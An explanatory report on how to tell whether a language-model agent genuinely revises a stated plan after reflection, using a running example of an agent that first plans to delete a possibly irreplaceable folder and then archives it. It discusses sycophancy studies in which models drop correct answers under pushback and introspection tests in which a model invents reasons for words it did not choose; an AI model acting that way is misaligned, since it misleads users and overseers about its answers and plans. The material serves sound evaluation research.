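# Can language models revise their stated intentions after reflection, and how can self-correction be measured?

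## What counts as revising an intention

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies and researchers now run these models as agents, with software that carries out the commands the model writes so that it can search files, run code or send messages. Agents often state what they will do before they do it. Here, a *stated intention* is an explicit statement, in the model's reply, plan or reasoning, of what it will do next or later. Sometimes this statement changes after the model reviews its plan. People who supervise agents want to know whether the review caused the change and whether the new plan is better, because an agent that catches its own bad plans needs less supervision.

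The rest of this report uses one example. A developer asks an agent to free disk space on a server that is almost full. The agent lists the directories, finds a large folder of old experiment runs and writes that it will delete the folder. It then re-examines the plan in a few sentences, notes that the folder may hold the only copies of the results, and writes that it will archive the folder on another drive instead. Both plans free the space, but the developer can undo only the second.

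Most people would call this a change of mind. Whether it is one depends on how the model produced the two plans and on what an intention is.

### How a model produces a plan

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token it knows, and the program turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random in proportion to them. This drawing is *sampling*. The program adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting called *temperature* controls how far the draw favors the leading candidates. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

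*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

Suppose that at a temperature of 1, an agent has a 70% chance of following the words "I will" with "delete" and a 30% chance of following them with "archive". Starting from the same text, it would announce the archive plan in about three runs out of ten without having reconsidered anything. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the split to about 84% and 16%, and raising it to 2 changes it to about 60% and 40%. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most likely word, "delete".

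At each step, the model reads a text called its *context*, which contains the developer's request, the instructions, what the model has written so far and the output of any commands. Within a task, nothing else carries over between steps except stored intermediate results that the program could recompute from the same text. The agent's earlier sentence about deleting the folder therefore affects its later behavior only by being in the context. If the task runs long and the software trims or summarizes old material, that sentence can be lost.

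Many models write out reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. This text enters the context, so it can influence what comes after. *Reflection* here means text in which a model re-examines something it has already produced, whether or not it was prompted to. In an agent that uses tools, the model writes a command, the software runs it and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. Each pass can bring in facts that the model did not have when it stated its plan. A pass can also end the chance to revise, since the model can't revise a plan to delete something after the delete command has run.

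### Plans that resist reconsideration

Philosophers disagree about what intentions are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intention for the future from the intention with which someone acts and from acting intentionally, and it describes an ongoing dispute over whether intending is a mental state at all. The folder case concerns intention for the future, and the most useful account of that is Bratman's in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992). Bratman asks what intentions do for an agent who has limited time and needs to coordinate, and leaves aside what they are made of.

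On this account, an intention is part of a larger, partial plan. Bratman gives the example of intending to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday. He still has to decide how to get to the airport, and his other plans limit the options. He can't take an afternoon limousine because he has arranged to meet a friend that afternoon. When the time comes, the intention normally controls what the person does. Similarly, an agent that intended to delete the folder would check whether it had permission, and it would not schedule a job that reads from the folder an hour later.

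Stability is the feature of intention that matters most here. Someone who has settled on a course is normally disposed not to reopen the question unless a relevant belief or desire changes, and Bratman treats this resistance as part of what defines an intention. New beliefs differ in how strongly they call for reconsideration. If an agent that intends to delete the folder learns that it is locked and cannot be deleted, the agent has to reconsider, because no one can rationally intend what they believe they cannot do. If the agent learns that the folder is even bigger than it looked, it has another reason to delete it and no reason to reconsider. If the agent finds a file in the folder that someone edited yesterday, deletion is still possible but less attractive. Bratman calls this sort of change a prima facie trigger, meaning that it gives the agent a reason to reconsider but does not make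 reconsideration mandatory.

Bratman argues that an agent should not accept every such invitation to reconsider, because reconsidering takes time and can unsettle other plans that depend on the intention. He is replying to the philosopher Donald Davidson, who compared an intention to an interim report, a judgment of what is best given present knowledge. On Davidson's view there would be little reason to hold back. For Bratman, it can be reasonable to carry out an intention that one would have dropped after reflection, so long as the benefit of dropping it would not have justified the time and disruption. In the case of the folder, reconsidering is worthwhile because it takes only a few hundred tokens and could save the only copy of someone's results.

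Bratman adds that when reconsidering would obviously be worthwhile, a person must reconsider, unless they have special reason to distrust their own judgment. This exception matters for language models because sticking to the plan may be the better policy if a model's second thoughts tend to be worse than its first. Bratman also conjectures that people who design a planning machine may choose its habits of reconsideration purely by their long-run results, even if those habits sometimes keep it on a plan that it would obviously do better to drop.

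Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, distinguishes *reconsidering* an intention, which means suspending the commitment and deliberating again, from *revising* it, which means adjusting one's plans if the deliberation comes out differently. An agent might reconsider deleting a folder and still decide to delete it, and a test that counts only changed plans will miss that reconsideration. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, discusses plans that people abandon without any reconsideration. In this report, *revision* means a change of stated intention that results from reflection and is not explained by ordinary variation, which is a narrower use than Cariani's.

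None of this requires deciding whether a language model has a mind. Cariani similarly argues that whether intentions reduce to beliefs and desires hardly matters for designing an artificial agent, provided that intentions play a distinct role in how the agent works. In the folder case, the corresponding question is whether the announcement plays any such role in what the agent does next.

### When an agent may drop a goal

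Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), formalized parts of Bratman's account in logic by specifying when an agent may give up a goal. Their central notion is the persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal that *p* if it wants *p* to become true, believes that *p* is not yet true, and will not drop the goal until it believes either that *p* has come about or that *p* never will. They define an intention to act as a persistent goal of having done the action while believing, just beforehand, that one was about to do it. This belief condition excludes accidents, so an agent that intended to delete a folder but wiped it through a mistyped command would not have carried out its intention.

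These two conditions are so strict that an agent bound by them would still delete the folder after thinking that it may hold the only copies, because that thought gives the agent no reason to believe that the deletion has happened or is impossible. Cohen and Levesque also allow a looser commitment, which the agent may drop when some further specified condition holds. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) treats this as a choice among commitment strategies. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention.) The table applies the paper's three strategies to the folder.

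| Strategy | The agent keeps its intention until | Can doubts about the only copies end the plan to delete? |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has succeeded | No |
| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success is possible | No |
| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | Yes, if the doubts remove deletion from its goals |

Only an open-minded agent can do what the agent in the folder case appears to do. But under the open-minded rule, an agent can drop a goal for a sound reason or on a whim. Rao and Georgeff also mention a mixed agent that will change its ends but never reconsiders a means it has committed to. The folder agent does the opposite, keeping its end, free disk space, and changing the means. A description of a revision therefore has to state whether the end or the means changed, or two observers can look at the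 same transcript and disagree about whether the intention survived.

### Bold and cautious agents

How often an agent should reconsider its intentions is partly an empirical question, and researchers began testing it in the early 1990s with a simulated grid called Tileworld. An agent moves around the grid filling holes for points while new holes appear and old ones vanish. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified version to compare agents that differed in how often they reconsidered. A cautious agent did so at every time step, a bold agent only after finishing its current task, and others fell in between. According to Cariani's summary, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time reconsidering settled questions, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

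In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, with 14 degrees of commitment, 11 rates of change and 51 trials in each condition. The most committed agent scored higher than the least committed one at every rate. Its lead grew and then shrank as the world sped up, and was too small to be statistically significant at the slowest and fastest settings. Pollack's explanation is that a faster world leaves less time to deliberate, which favors commitment, but also makes each missed opportunity more harmful.

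The two studies disagree about the fastest worlds, where Kinny and Georgeff found an advantage for caution and Pollack found none. Their designs may explain the difference. Kinny and Georgeff's agents reconsidered at fixed intervals, while Pollack's ignored options that clashed with their current plans unless an option looked important enough to override the filter, so even a committed agent could respond to a major change. In both studies, more reconsideration did not reliably improve results, and a high rate of revision in a language model is not a merit in itself. Tileworld is a poor guide to how much revision is right for the folder, because an agent that chooses badly there loses points and keeps playing, and nothing in it corresponds to destroying the only copy of a file.

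Older planning agents stored intentions explicitly and had a rule for dropping them. Language agents mostly lack such a rule. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compared ten older architectures with current agent software. They found working versions of several older components, including agents with explicit beliefs and intentions and agents that check their actions against a graph of what they meant to do. They found no general-purpose mechanism that governs when a commitment continues, pauses or ends. A single coder did the grading, so it is provisional. Still, it suggests that in a typical agent, a plan is only as stable as the model makes it when rereading its own words.

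### Correcting an answer and correcting a plan

*Self-correction* here means a revision, or a change of answer, that improves on the original by a standard fixed beforehand. It is *intrinsic* when the model gets no new information, tools or outside feedback between its first and second attempts, so any improvement has to come from further work on text it already had. For example, the correction is intrinsic if the agent identifies that the files may be the only copies because the directory listing it had already read showed no backup. If the developer writes that the folder holds thesis data, or the delete command returns an error, the agent is responding to feedback, which is a different but also useful ability.

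Most experiments on self-correction ask models to check their answers to problems. A model that first gives 17 × 24 as 398 and then as 408 has corrected itself, which anyone can confirm with a calculator. A plan is harder to grade because several plans may be acceptable, and what counts as an improvement may depend on what the developer values. The model also has yet to act, and its action may not match the plan. Changing a plan, unlike changing an answer, can also disrupt what the agent or other people have already arranged around it. Results on answers are evidence about whether a model can find a fault in its own work, but not about whether it will then act differently.

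### Other explanations for the changed plan

The folder transcript fits at least five stories in which reflection did no work.

The simplest explanation for a changed plan is random sampling. Suppose a model says it will delete some files, then writes that they are the only copies and says it will archive them instead. If it had a 70% chance of choosing deletion and a 30% chance of choosing archiving, asking it again would sometimes produce the archive plan whatever it wrote in between, so the sentences about the only copies may not have caused the change.

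The model may also be deferring to the user. A request to review the plan can suggest that something is wrong with it, and models tend to move toward what a user seems to want, which is called sycophancy. In that case, the model would have dropped a good plan as readily as a bad one.

New information is a better reason to change an intention. Yang (2026), in *Proactive AI*, describes an assistant that plans in the evening to wish a user luck with an interview the next morning, then learns that the interview has been cancelled. The assistant should drop the message, and Yang's system requires it to recheck every pending message before sending it. This shows that the system can respond to new information, which is different from finding a fault in a plan by thinking about it. Similarly, if the folder agent listed the files again while reflecting and saw yesterday's edit, any resulting change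 of plan would be due to the new listing rather than the reflection.

An agent's plan may drift over a long task. The sentence about deleting may be thousands of tokens back, or a summary may have left it out, so the agent makes a new plan from recent context. The transcript doesn't show when the old plan lapsed. Makowski describes a similar case in humans, where people abandon plans without reconsidering them.

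Finally, the model may never have had an intention. It can write "I will delete the folder" because the sentence fits that point in the task, without having decided to do it, just as it can report a hidden choice that it never made. Yang's system distinguishes a message it has scheduled from a time it has set aside to decide whether to write one. An agent that has only set aside the time does not yet have a plan that it could revise.

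These explanations can also combine, and a single transcript cannot separate them, however thoughtful the reflection in it reads. To call the archive plan a revision, and then to call it a correction that matters, an investigator has to establish the following, in this order:

1. The agent had an intention to delete the folder, firm enough to shape what it did next.
2. The plan changes more often after reflection than it does when the model merely runs again or answers the same question again.
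3. The request to reflect did not give away the desired answer or bring in new facts, and sound plans survive it more often than faulty ones.
4. The archive plan is better by a standard that the investigator chose before seeing it. A change can be a genuine revision and fail here, in which case it is a revision for the worse.
5. The content of the reflection produced the change, so that altering or removing the remark about the only copies alters how often the agent switches.
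6. The agent then archives the folder, and does not run the delete command anyway.

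## Checking that there was an intention to revise

To test whether an agent revised its plan, we need a record of the first plan to compare with the second. In the folder case, the agent wrote that it would delete the folder before it wrote anything about archiving. Transcripts are often less complete. Suppose the agent had announced only the archive plan and, when the developer asked about it later, had added that it first meant to delete the folder. The agent would be reporting a change of mind, but the earlier transcript would contain no plan to delete the folder.

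### Choices that appear only when someone asks

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses the term *deferred commitment* for the error of treating such a remark as evidence of an earlier plan. In the paper's example, a user tells a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 in secret and reply only "DONE", which it does. A few turns later, the user asks for the number and the model answers 7. This answer doesn't show that the model had already chosen 7 when it replied "DONE".

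But a model's state depends only on the text so far, which is the same in every game that has reached "DONE", so the model's state is the same too. Suppose someone plays the game a hundred times, with the temperature at zero until the last question and above zero for the answer, and some games end with 7 and others with 3 or 8. Since the games were identical until the program drew the final answer, the difference arose in that draw, and the model can't have picked 7 in one game and 3 in another beforehand. Removing the randomness doesn't mean the model chose a number earlier. A model that always answers 7 has a standing preference for 7 in every game, and it produces the answer from a state that now includes the question.

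Shkolnikov ran a version of the game with ten numbered options on the open-weight models Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. When the prompt told the models to choose secretly, their later answers spread across the ten options. But when the prompt named the secret choice, they gave it about 99.9% of their answer probability. Shkolnikov also let sampling pick an option and added it to the transcript, and the models then favored it in about 99% of branches. So the models reliably kept a choice once it was in the text. They also gave reasons for whichever option sampling had picked, although nothing shows that those reasons produced the pick. The folder agent could likewise give a reason for a deletion plan it never had.

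The same experiment matters for counting changes of plan. Earlier researchers had asked a model for its secret at several points in a conversation and interpreted the changing answers as a drifting belief. In Shkolnikov's games, the answers drifted only when the transcript recorded no choice, and the drift fell to essentially zero when it recorded one. An investigator who asked the folder agent about its intentions every few steps, with no plan on record, could therefore count several revisions even if the agent had never had a plan.

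Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, had made a similar argument about twenty questions. A person asks a model to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. The person then regenerates that last reply. Sometimes the model names a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, whereas someone who had thought of an object would name the same one again. On this account, the model never settles on an object, and each answer only narrows the set of objects it could still name. Shanahan and colleagues add that this is easy to fix, for example by having the agent record an object in a monologue that the user can't see.

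### What a secret number would do to the probabilities

A model that had settled on a number would leave a statistical trace. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for this trace in 17 models. They use *latent state persistence* to mean retaining something that the text does not contain.

Suppose a model settles on a number *x* between 1 and *n* before it hears any question, and answers honestly. If someone asks whether the number is *i*, it says yes only when *x* = *i*. Over many fresh games, the chance of a yes to that question is therefore the chance that the model picked *i*. The model picks exactly one number per game, so these chances add up to one:

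Σᵢ P(yes to "Is it *i*?") = Σᵢ P(*x* = *i*) = 1.

For example, a player who picks 7 in six games out of ten and 3 in the other four will say yes to "Is it 7?" 60% of the time, yes to "Is it 3?" 40% of the time, and no to any other number.

Huang and colleagues asked each model about each number from 1 to 10 in 200 separate games and added up the rates at which it said yes. For 11 of the 17 models the sum was below 0.05, so they almost always answered no. Their explanation is that the models were estimating whether a guess was right. Any one guess out of ten is probably wrong, so "no" is the most likely answer to each. The sum was near 1 for three models: a version of GPT-4o (1.085), Llama 3.1 8B (0.98) and Llama 3.1 405B (1.195).

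However, a sum near one does not prove that a model held a number, so the check can only rule out a held number. The same version of GPT-4o scored 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3, 1.6 when it was 1 to 5, and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. A player with a number in mind would score one for every range, so the result for ten numbers looks like a coincidence.

The design also limits what the low sums can show. The researchers wrote the line in which the assistant says it has thought of a number, so even the reasoning models had no turn in which to pick one. By Shkolnikov's argument, every game was in the same state when the question was asked, so no game could have had its own number, however capable the model. The sums measure how models answer when someone credits them with a choice they had no chance to make.

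In a longer game, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o up to 250 questions comparing a secret object with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o finished 13.5% of 200 games without contradicting itself. They attribute the contradictions to GPT-4o having no object in mind. But when they gave it the correct rankings and named the object again at every step, the figure rose only to 27.5%, so much of the inconsistency must have another cause.

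Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, had models host a game of Hangman and gave them a turn in which to choose a secret word. The models could reason in private before each reply. After four turns, the researchers split the conversation into branches. In one they asked for the secret word, and in the others they asked about candidate words that fitted the clues. A game counted as consistent if the model confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the rest. When the software discarded the private reasoning after each turn, as chat software commonly does, between 2% and 12% of games were consistent, depending on the model. When it kept the reasoning, the range was 82% to 98%. Keeping the reasoning helped less in a second game, in which the model played a patient with an undisclosed illness. Between 16% and 82% of those games were consistent.

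Baldelli and colleagues also prove that an agent seeing only the public conversation can't guarantee both secrecy and consistency. Suppose the clues fit both "jazz" and "fuzz", and the player guesses the letter J. The right reply depends on the secret word, but the agent reads the same text in either case, so its probability of giving each reply is the same for both words. For the folder agent, this means a plan written in hidden reasoning lasts only as long as the software keeps that reasoning in the context.

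### Intentions inferred from how behavior adapts

The choice of a secret number is arbitrary, since nothing in the game favors 7 over 3. A nearly full disk gives an agent a reason to delete something, and the agent could act on that reason without storing any private choice. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by purpose. In its simplest example, Alice waters her plants but would stop if they were certain to grow anyway, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow. In another example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would call off the fire if he were guaranteed the money, but not if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he intended to get the money and did not intend to destroy the car.

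Formally, let an agent follow a policy π when it could have followed another policy π̂, and let *U* be its utility, a number for how well things go by its own lights. The agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make the alternative at least as good:

E(*U* | π) ≤ E(*U* | π̂, with the outcome guaranteed).

A further condition excludes side effects by requiring that every guaranteed outcome be necessary for the inequality to hold. The definition covers means as well as ends. For example, a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were already there.

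An observer can't see an agent's utility, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioral definition: an agent intended an outcome if it acts differently once the observer guarantees that outcome. In one test, a user who feared a heart attack asked GPT-4 about chewing aspirin, and it told the user to call for emergency help and not self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, so under this definition it had intended to get the user medical help. In another test, GPT-4 had instructions to get the user to say "banana". It dropped hints about yellow fruit, stopped when the user said the word, and carried on when the user said "apple".

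These results are consistent with the secret-number argument, which rules out hidden choices that differ between identical transcripts. A model can still be disposed to pursue the same end in all of those transcripts. However, the definition covers only the purpose behind an action, and Ward and colleagues explicitly set aside intentions for the future. An agent could respond sensibly to its circumstances at every step without keeping to a plan from one step to the next.

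The behavioral version also depends on a demanding assumption. Ward and colleagues prove that this version agrees with the original definition if the agent always chooses the best available policy, however circumstances change, and switches only when another policy is strictly better. They argue that GPT-4 comes close enough for the test to be useful, but concede that it is unclear how far the assumption holds for language models. One of their own examples shows how the test could mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But perhaps GPT-4 had not connected the instructions with C-4 until the added sentence named it, or perhaps the name led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. In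 either case, the added sentence changed more than whether the user already knew how to make C-4, which is all the test meant it to change.

Randomness can also distort the results, because a model that answers at random will often change its answer when asked again. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, therefore set the temperature to zero and counted adaptations over many multiple-choice cases. For instance, a model that suggested a painkiller for a headache had to pick a different helpful option after learning that the user had already taken one. The largest models of the time scored close to perfect, and the smallest scored worst. However, a model can do well on this test by interpreting each prompt sensibly, without maintaining a plan.

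### Answers that settle before they appear

Although two identical transcripts can't contain different hidden choices, a model can still work out from the text what it is about to write. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured how early this happens in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In the main task the model had to say whether the sum of four numbers was even, in five lines with the verdict on the last. At each token before the verdict, the researchers computed how probable the model would make each answer if the answer came next, and took the difference:

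δ = log P(yes) − log P(no).

Zhang and colleagues counted the answer as settled from the first point where δ favored the eventual answer by at least 2, a probability of about 88%, and did not switch sides afterwards. On average, this happened 17 to 20 tokens before the verdict was readable, depending on the version of the even-sum task, and 31 tokens before it in a task that compared two sums. The model got about 16% of the comparisons wrong, and its settled preference matched its wrong answers as well as its right ones, so δ tracks what the model will write, whether or not it is true. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have measured belief. When they altered the model's internal activity to shift δ, the written answer did not reliably change to match.

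G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, report a similar result for open-ended requests. Models trained to act as assistants largely settle the topic of a reply before its first token, while the base models they were built from do not. If someone else begins the reply on a different topic, the assistant model becomes less certain about what to write next, as it would if that opening conflicted with something it had prepared.

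The folder agent may therefore have settled on deletion shortly before writing that it would delete. This is evidence for an internal preference, but Zhang and colleagues measured it over a few dozen tokens and between two fixed answers, while an agent's plan has to last much longer and can take many forms. The finding also matters for later steps, because a model could settle on archiving before it writes the sentences that appear to argue for it. Researchers can examine this possibility by tracking the decision through the reasoning.

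### Asking a model whether it meant a word

The obvious shortcut is to ask the agent whether it meant to delete the folder. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested how well models answer such questions. Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in the model's reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually called it an accident.

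Lindsey then repeated the test with *concept injection*, adding the pattern of internal activity associated with a concept to the model's own activity. When Lindsey added the pattern for "bread" while the model processed the original sentence, the model more often accepted the word as intended. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, adding the pattern for a different word did not have this effect, and neither did adding the matching pattern after the reply. The model's judgment must therefore depend partly on its state before the word appeared, not only on rereading the conversation.

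This is some of the best evidence that a model can check its output against an earlier internal state, but it also shows that the check can fail badly. The model took responsibility for a word it had not chosen and made up an explanation for why the word had come to mind. Lindsey calls such abilities highly unreliable. In a related test, Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named an injected concept about 20% of the time.

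Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that even the successes show a model inspecting its own states. They added trials in which an odd prompt, rather than a change to the model's internal activity, pushed it toward a concept. Four open models often reported an injection anyway, which suggests that they were detecting something unusual, whatever its source. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced the detection of injected concepts in the open model Qwen-32B, but leaves open whether the signal it found would distinguish injected concepts from prompted ones.

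A general sense that something is odd can't fully explain the "bread" result, because the injected concept had to match the word. A simple comparison between the word and the earlier activity could explain it. That would be good enough for an investigator, who needs an accurate answer, whether or not it counts as introspection. But the models aren't accurate enough, so if the folder agent confirms that it had meant to delete the folder, its answer adds little to the evidence of a written plan and can't make up for the lack of one.

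### Fixing the plan to delete

An investigator should test only intentions that the agent has written down, save them before anyone prompts reflection, and vary the circumstances to see whether the plan changes. In the folder example, the investigator saves the transcript up to the end of the sentence announcing the deletion, along with the model version and sampling settings, so that every later comparison can start from the same state. The record should list the goal (freeing disk space) separately from the means (deleting the folder). If the sentence occurs in hidden reasoning, the investigator has to check that the software passes that reasoning on to the next step.

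If an agent has not stated a plan, researchers can ask it for one, but asking may cause the agent to form a plan it didn't already have. This is not a problem as long as every condition in the experiment includes the request and nobody treats the answer as a report of what the agent would have done unasked.

An agent's written plan can still be a stock phrase. To test whether it is, the investigator can add a fact to the command output just after the agent announces the plan, then let the agent continue.

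| New fact | What an agent that means to free space by deleting the folder should do |
|---|---|
| The disk now has plenty of free space | Drop the deletion |
| The folder is read-only | Ask for permission or look for space elsewhere |
| Another job will read from the folder in an hour | Move the job, delay the deletion or choose another folder |
| An unrelated folder has a new name | Keep the plan |

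The unrelated folder is meant to catch a model that changes its plans whenever the text changes, since such a model would appear to pass the other tests. The C-4 case illustrates why the wording matters. A message that an administrator has already cleared the disk may suggest that someone is watching, which might make the agent more careful. A plain reading of the free space is less likely to give that impression.

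These variations show whether the agent has a purpose and adjusts its actions to it, but the directory listing alone might produce the same behavior. The investigator should therefore run the same continuations from a copy of the transcript without the announcement. If the agent checks its permission to delete the folder in 18 of 20 runs with the announcement and 6 of 20 without it, the stated plan is shaping what the agent does next, which is the role Bratman gives to intentions. If the counts are 18 and 17, the agent was preparing to delete the folder anyway and the announcement had little effect. If the agent rarely prepares to delete anything in either version, the announcement probably didn't express a real plan, and the archive plan may be the first one the agent had.

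Each of these comparisons needs repeated runs, since sampling alone can change the plan.

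## Measuring ordinary variation first

Before crediting reflection with a change of plan, an investigator needs to know how often the plan would have changed anyway.

### How often two draws disagree

Suppose the agent states plan *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and two statements are independent draws. Both will be plan *i* with probability *p*ᵢ², so the chance that they differ is

P(change) = 1 − Σᵢ *p*ᵢ².

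Suppose an agent announces deletion 70% of the time and archiving 30% of the time. An investigator who recorded one plan, restarted the agent from the same text and recorded another would see an apparent change of mind in 1 − (0.49 + 0.09), or 42%, of pairs without any reconsideration. The figure is 9.5% for a 95/5 split and 75% for four equally likely plans. The 70/30 agent goes from deletion to archiving in 21% of pairs and from archiving to deletion in another 21%, so the overall share of each plan stays the same.

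Researchers can correct for ordinary variation by measuring and subtracting it. Ning and Li (2026) did this in *Same Agent, Different Answers* for a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. The system answered 400 questions twice with a small document collection and twice with a larger one. Answers from different collections disagreed in meaning 21.1% of the time, but answers from the same collection disagreed 10.9% of the time, so the larger collection accounts for the remaining 10.25 points. For plans, the corresponding figure is the *excess change rate*, which is the change rate after reflection minus the change rate in a control condition.

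However, comparing random pairs is an insensitive way to detect a shift. Ning and Li show that when answers must match exactly, the excess disagreement equals half the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities. If reflection raised the share of archive plans from 30% to 70%, disagreement between plans made before and after reflection would rise only from 42% to 58%, so a 40-point shift would appear as 16 points. An investigator can avoid this by starting every run from the same saved transcript, in which the model announces a plan to delete. The change rate is then the share of runs that end with another plan, and the full 40-point shift is visible.

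### The selection trap

Investigators who start from a chosen plan face a different problem, because they tend to choose alarming plans. Suppose an agent states a harmful plan in 10% of runs, and the investigator asks it to reflect only in those runs. If the second plan is just a fresh draw, it will be harmless 90% of the time. The investigator could mistake this for excellent self-correction, even though the same procedure would turn 10% of the harmless plans into harmful ones and leave the overall share of harmful plans at 10%. Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean.

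In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked current models to judge the conduct in 240 short moral stories, sampling each model 21 times per story to learn its usual verdict. They then replayed a conversation containing one of the model's own verdicts, added a line of pushback from the user and asked for the verdict again. When the replayed verdict was one the model rarely gave, the model tended to return to its usual one. The effect was between 32.5 and 76.8 percentage points in nine of ten models, and the content of the pushback made little difference. Huang and Zhang conclude that the flip rate (how often a model changes its verdict after pushback), when measured on these rare verdicts, mostly reflects the model's own distribution of answers, not deference to the user.

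Investigators can still study rare harmful plans, but they have to run the control condition on the same selected transcripts. The drift back to the usual plan then appears in both conditions and cancels out when they subtract one result from the other.

### The pull of the first statement

A fresh draw is a poor control by itself, because in a real conversation the first plan stays in the context and influences what the model writes next. Huang and Zhang measured this influence by planting a model's less common verdict in the conversation and asking again with no pushback. If the planted text had no effect, the models would have switched 79% of the time. They switched about 42% of the time when the context contained only the verdict, and about 31% when it also contained a supporting rationale of normal length. Doubling the length of the rationale lowered the rate to 29%. The effect also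 varied between models. On a long arithmetic task, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed at most 1.1% of their answers, where fresh draws would have disagreed 27% to 41% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26%.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) isolated the pull of a first answer by hiding that answer from the model. Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, received advice that agreed, disagreed or was blank, and chose again. Averaged over the kinds of advice, it changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was replaced with "xx" and 13.1% of the time when the answer was visible. With a visible answer and blank advice, it never changed. On a task so easy that Gemma's own answers were always right, it changed an incorrect answer planted by the researchers 74.5%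 of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own, so it wasn't merely copying the answer it saw.

Earlier text can also push a model away from what it said before. *B-score* (Vo, Taesiri and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o the same question 30 times in one conversation and compared the answers with those from separate conversations. In the single conversation, the share of its favorite option fell from 0.77 to 0.29 on questions that called for a random choice, and from 0.89 to 0.68 on questions that called for an opinion. This result may not carry over to plans, because varying the answer makes sense when the earlier "random" choices in a conversation are all identical. The models are also old. Still, the effect of the first statement can't be derived from the 42% formula and has to be measured, preferably with runs that each ask again only once.

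### Three ways to ask again

The investigator can rerun the folder case in three ways.

| Baseline | Procedure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh-context redraw | Cut the transcript just before the announcement and let the agent state a plan again | Sampling alone | The pull of the first plan and the effect of a second question |
| Re-ask | Keep the announcement and ask the agent to state its plan | Sampling with the first plan in view, plus the effect of a second question | The effect of that question's particular wording |
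| Paraphrased re-ask | Keep the announcement and ask in several wordings that mean the same | The same as a re-ask, plus sensitivity to harmless changes of wording | Whatever else a reflection prompt adds, such as length or a hint of doubt |

Suppose that 30% of redraws, 8% of re-asks and 25% of reflections replace the deletion plan with the archive plan. Re-asks are the right baseline for reflections because the agent has its announcement in view in both, and reflections exceed that baseline by 17 percentage points. Subtracting the redraw rate instead would wrongly suggest that reflection makes the agent more stubborn, because the redraws did not have the announcement in view. Comparing redraws with re-asks does show how much the announcement stabilizes the plan. If the agent switched in 30% of re-asks too, the announcement would have had no stabilizing effect, and the investigator would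 have reason to doubt that the agent had an intention of the kind Bratman describes.

The paraphrases matter because small changes to a prompt can move results by as much as the effect under study. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) tested how often models abandon a correct answer when a user objects. Moving an instruction about answer format from the objection into the original question raised that rate by 19 points in Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 points in Qwen3-4B, on the same 36 questions. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues put little weight on either figure alone, but the difference between the models was statistically significant. Huang and Zhang found that rewording one mild objection shifted its effect on Claude Sonnet 5 by about 20 points. An investigator who uses only one wording for the re-ask and one for the reflection request can't tell whether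 a difference in results comes from the reflection or the wording. Using several wordings of each makes that confusion less likely.

Re-asking is also harder to interpret with reasoning models, which may reconsider their plan in the chain of thought each time someone asks for it. The baseline then already includes some reflection, so subtracting the baseline gives the effect of *requesting* reflection, which may be small in a model that reflects without prompting. Measuring the effect of reflection itself also requires runs with reasoning turned off or minimized. Filler text and a complete restart can control for the extra writing that a reflection request produces.

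### Variation at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero does not always make a model's answers repeatable. *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) recommends zero temperature and neutral prompts for tests of self-correction, but also notes that GPT-4's answers varied a good deal even at zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes the same behavior in commercial model services.

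The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token comes first when two are almost tied.

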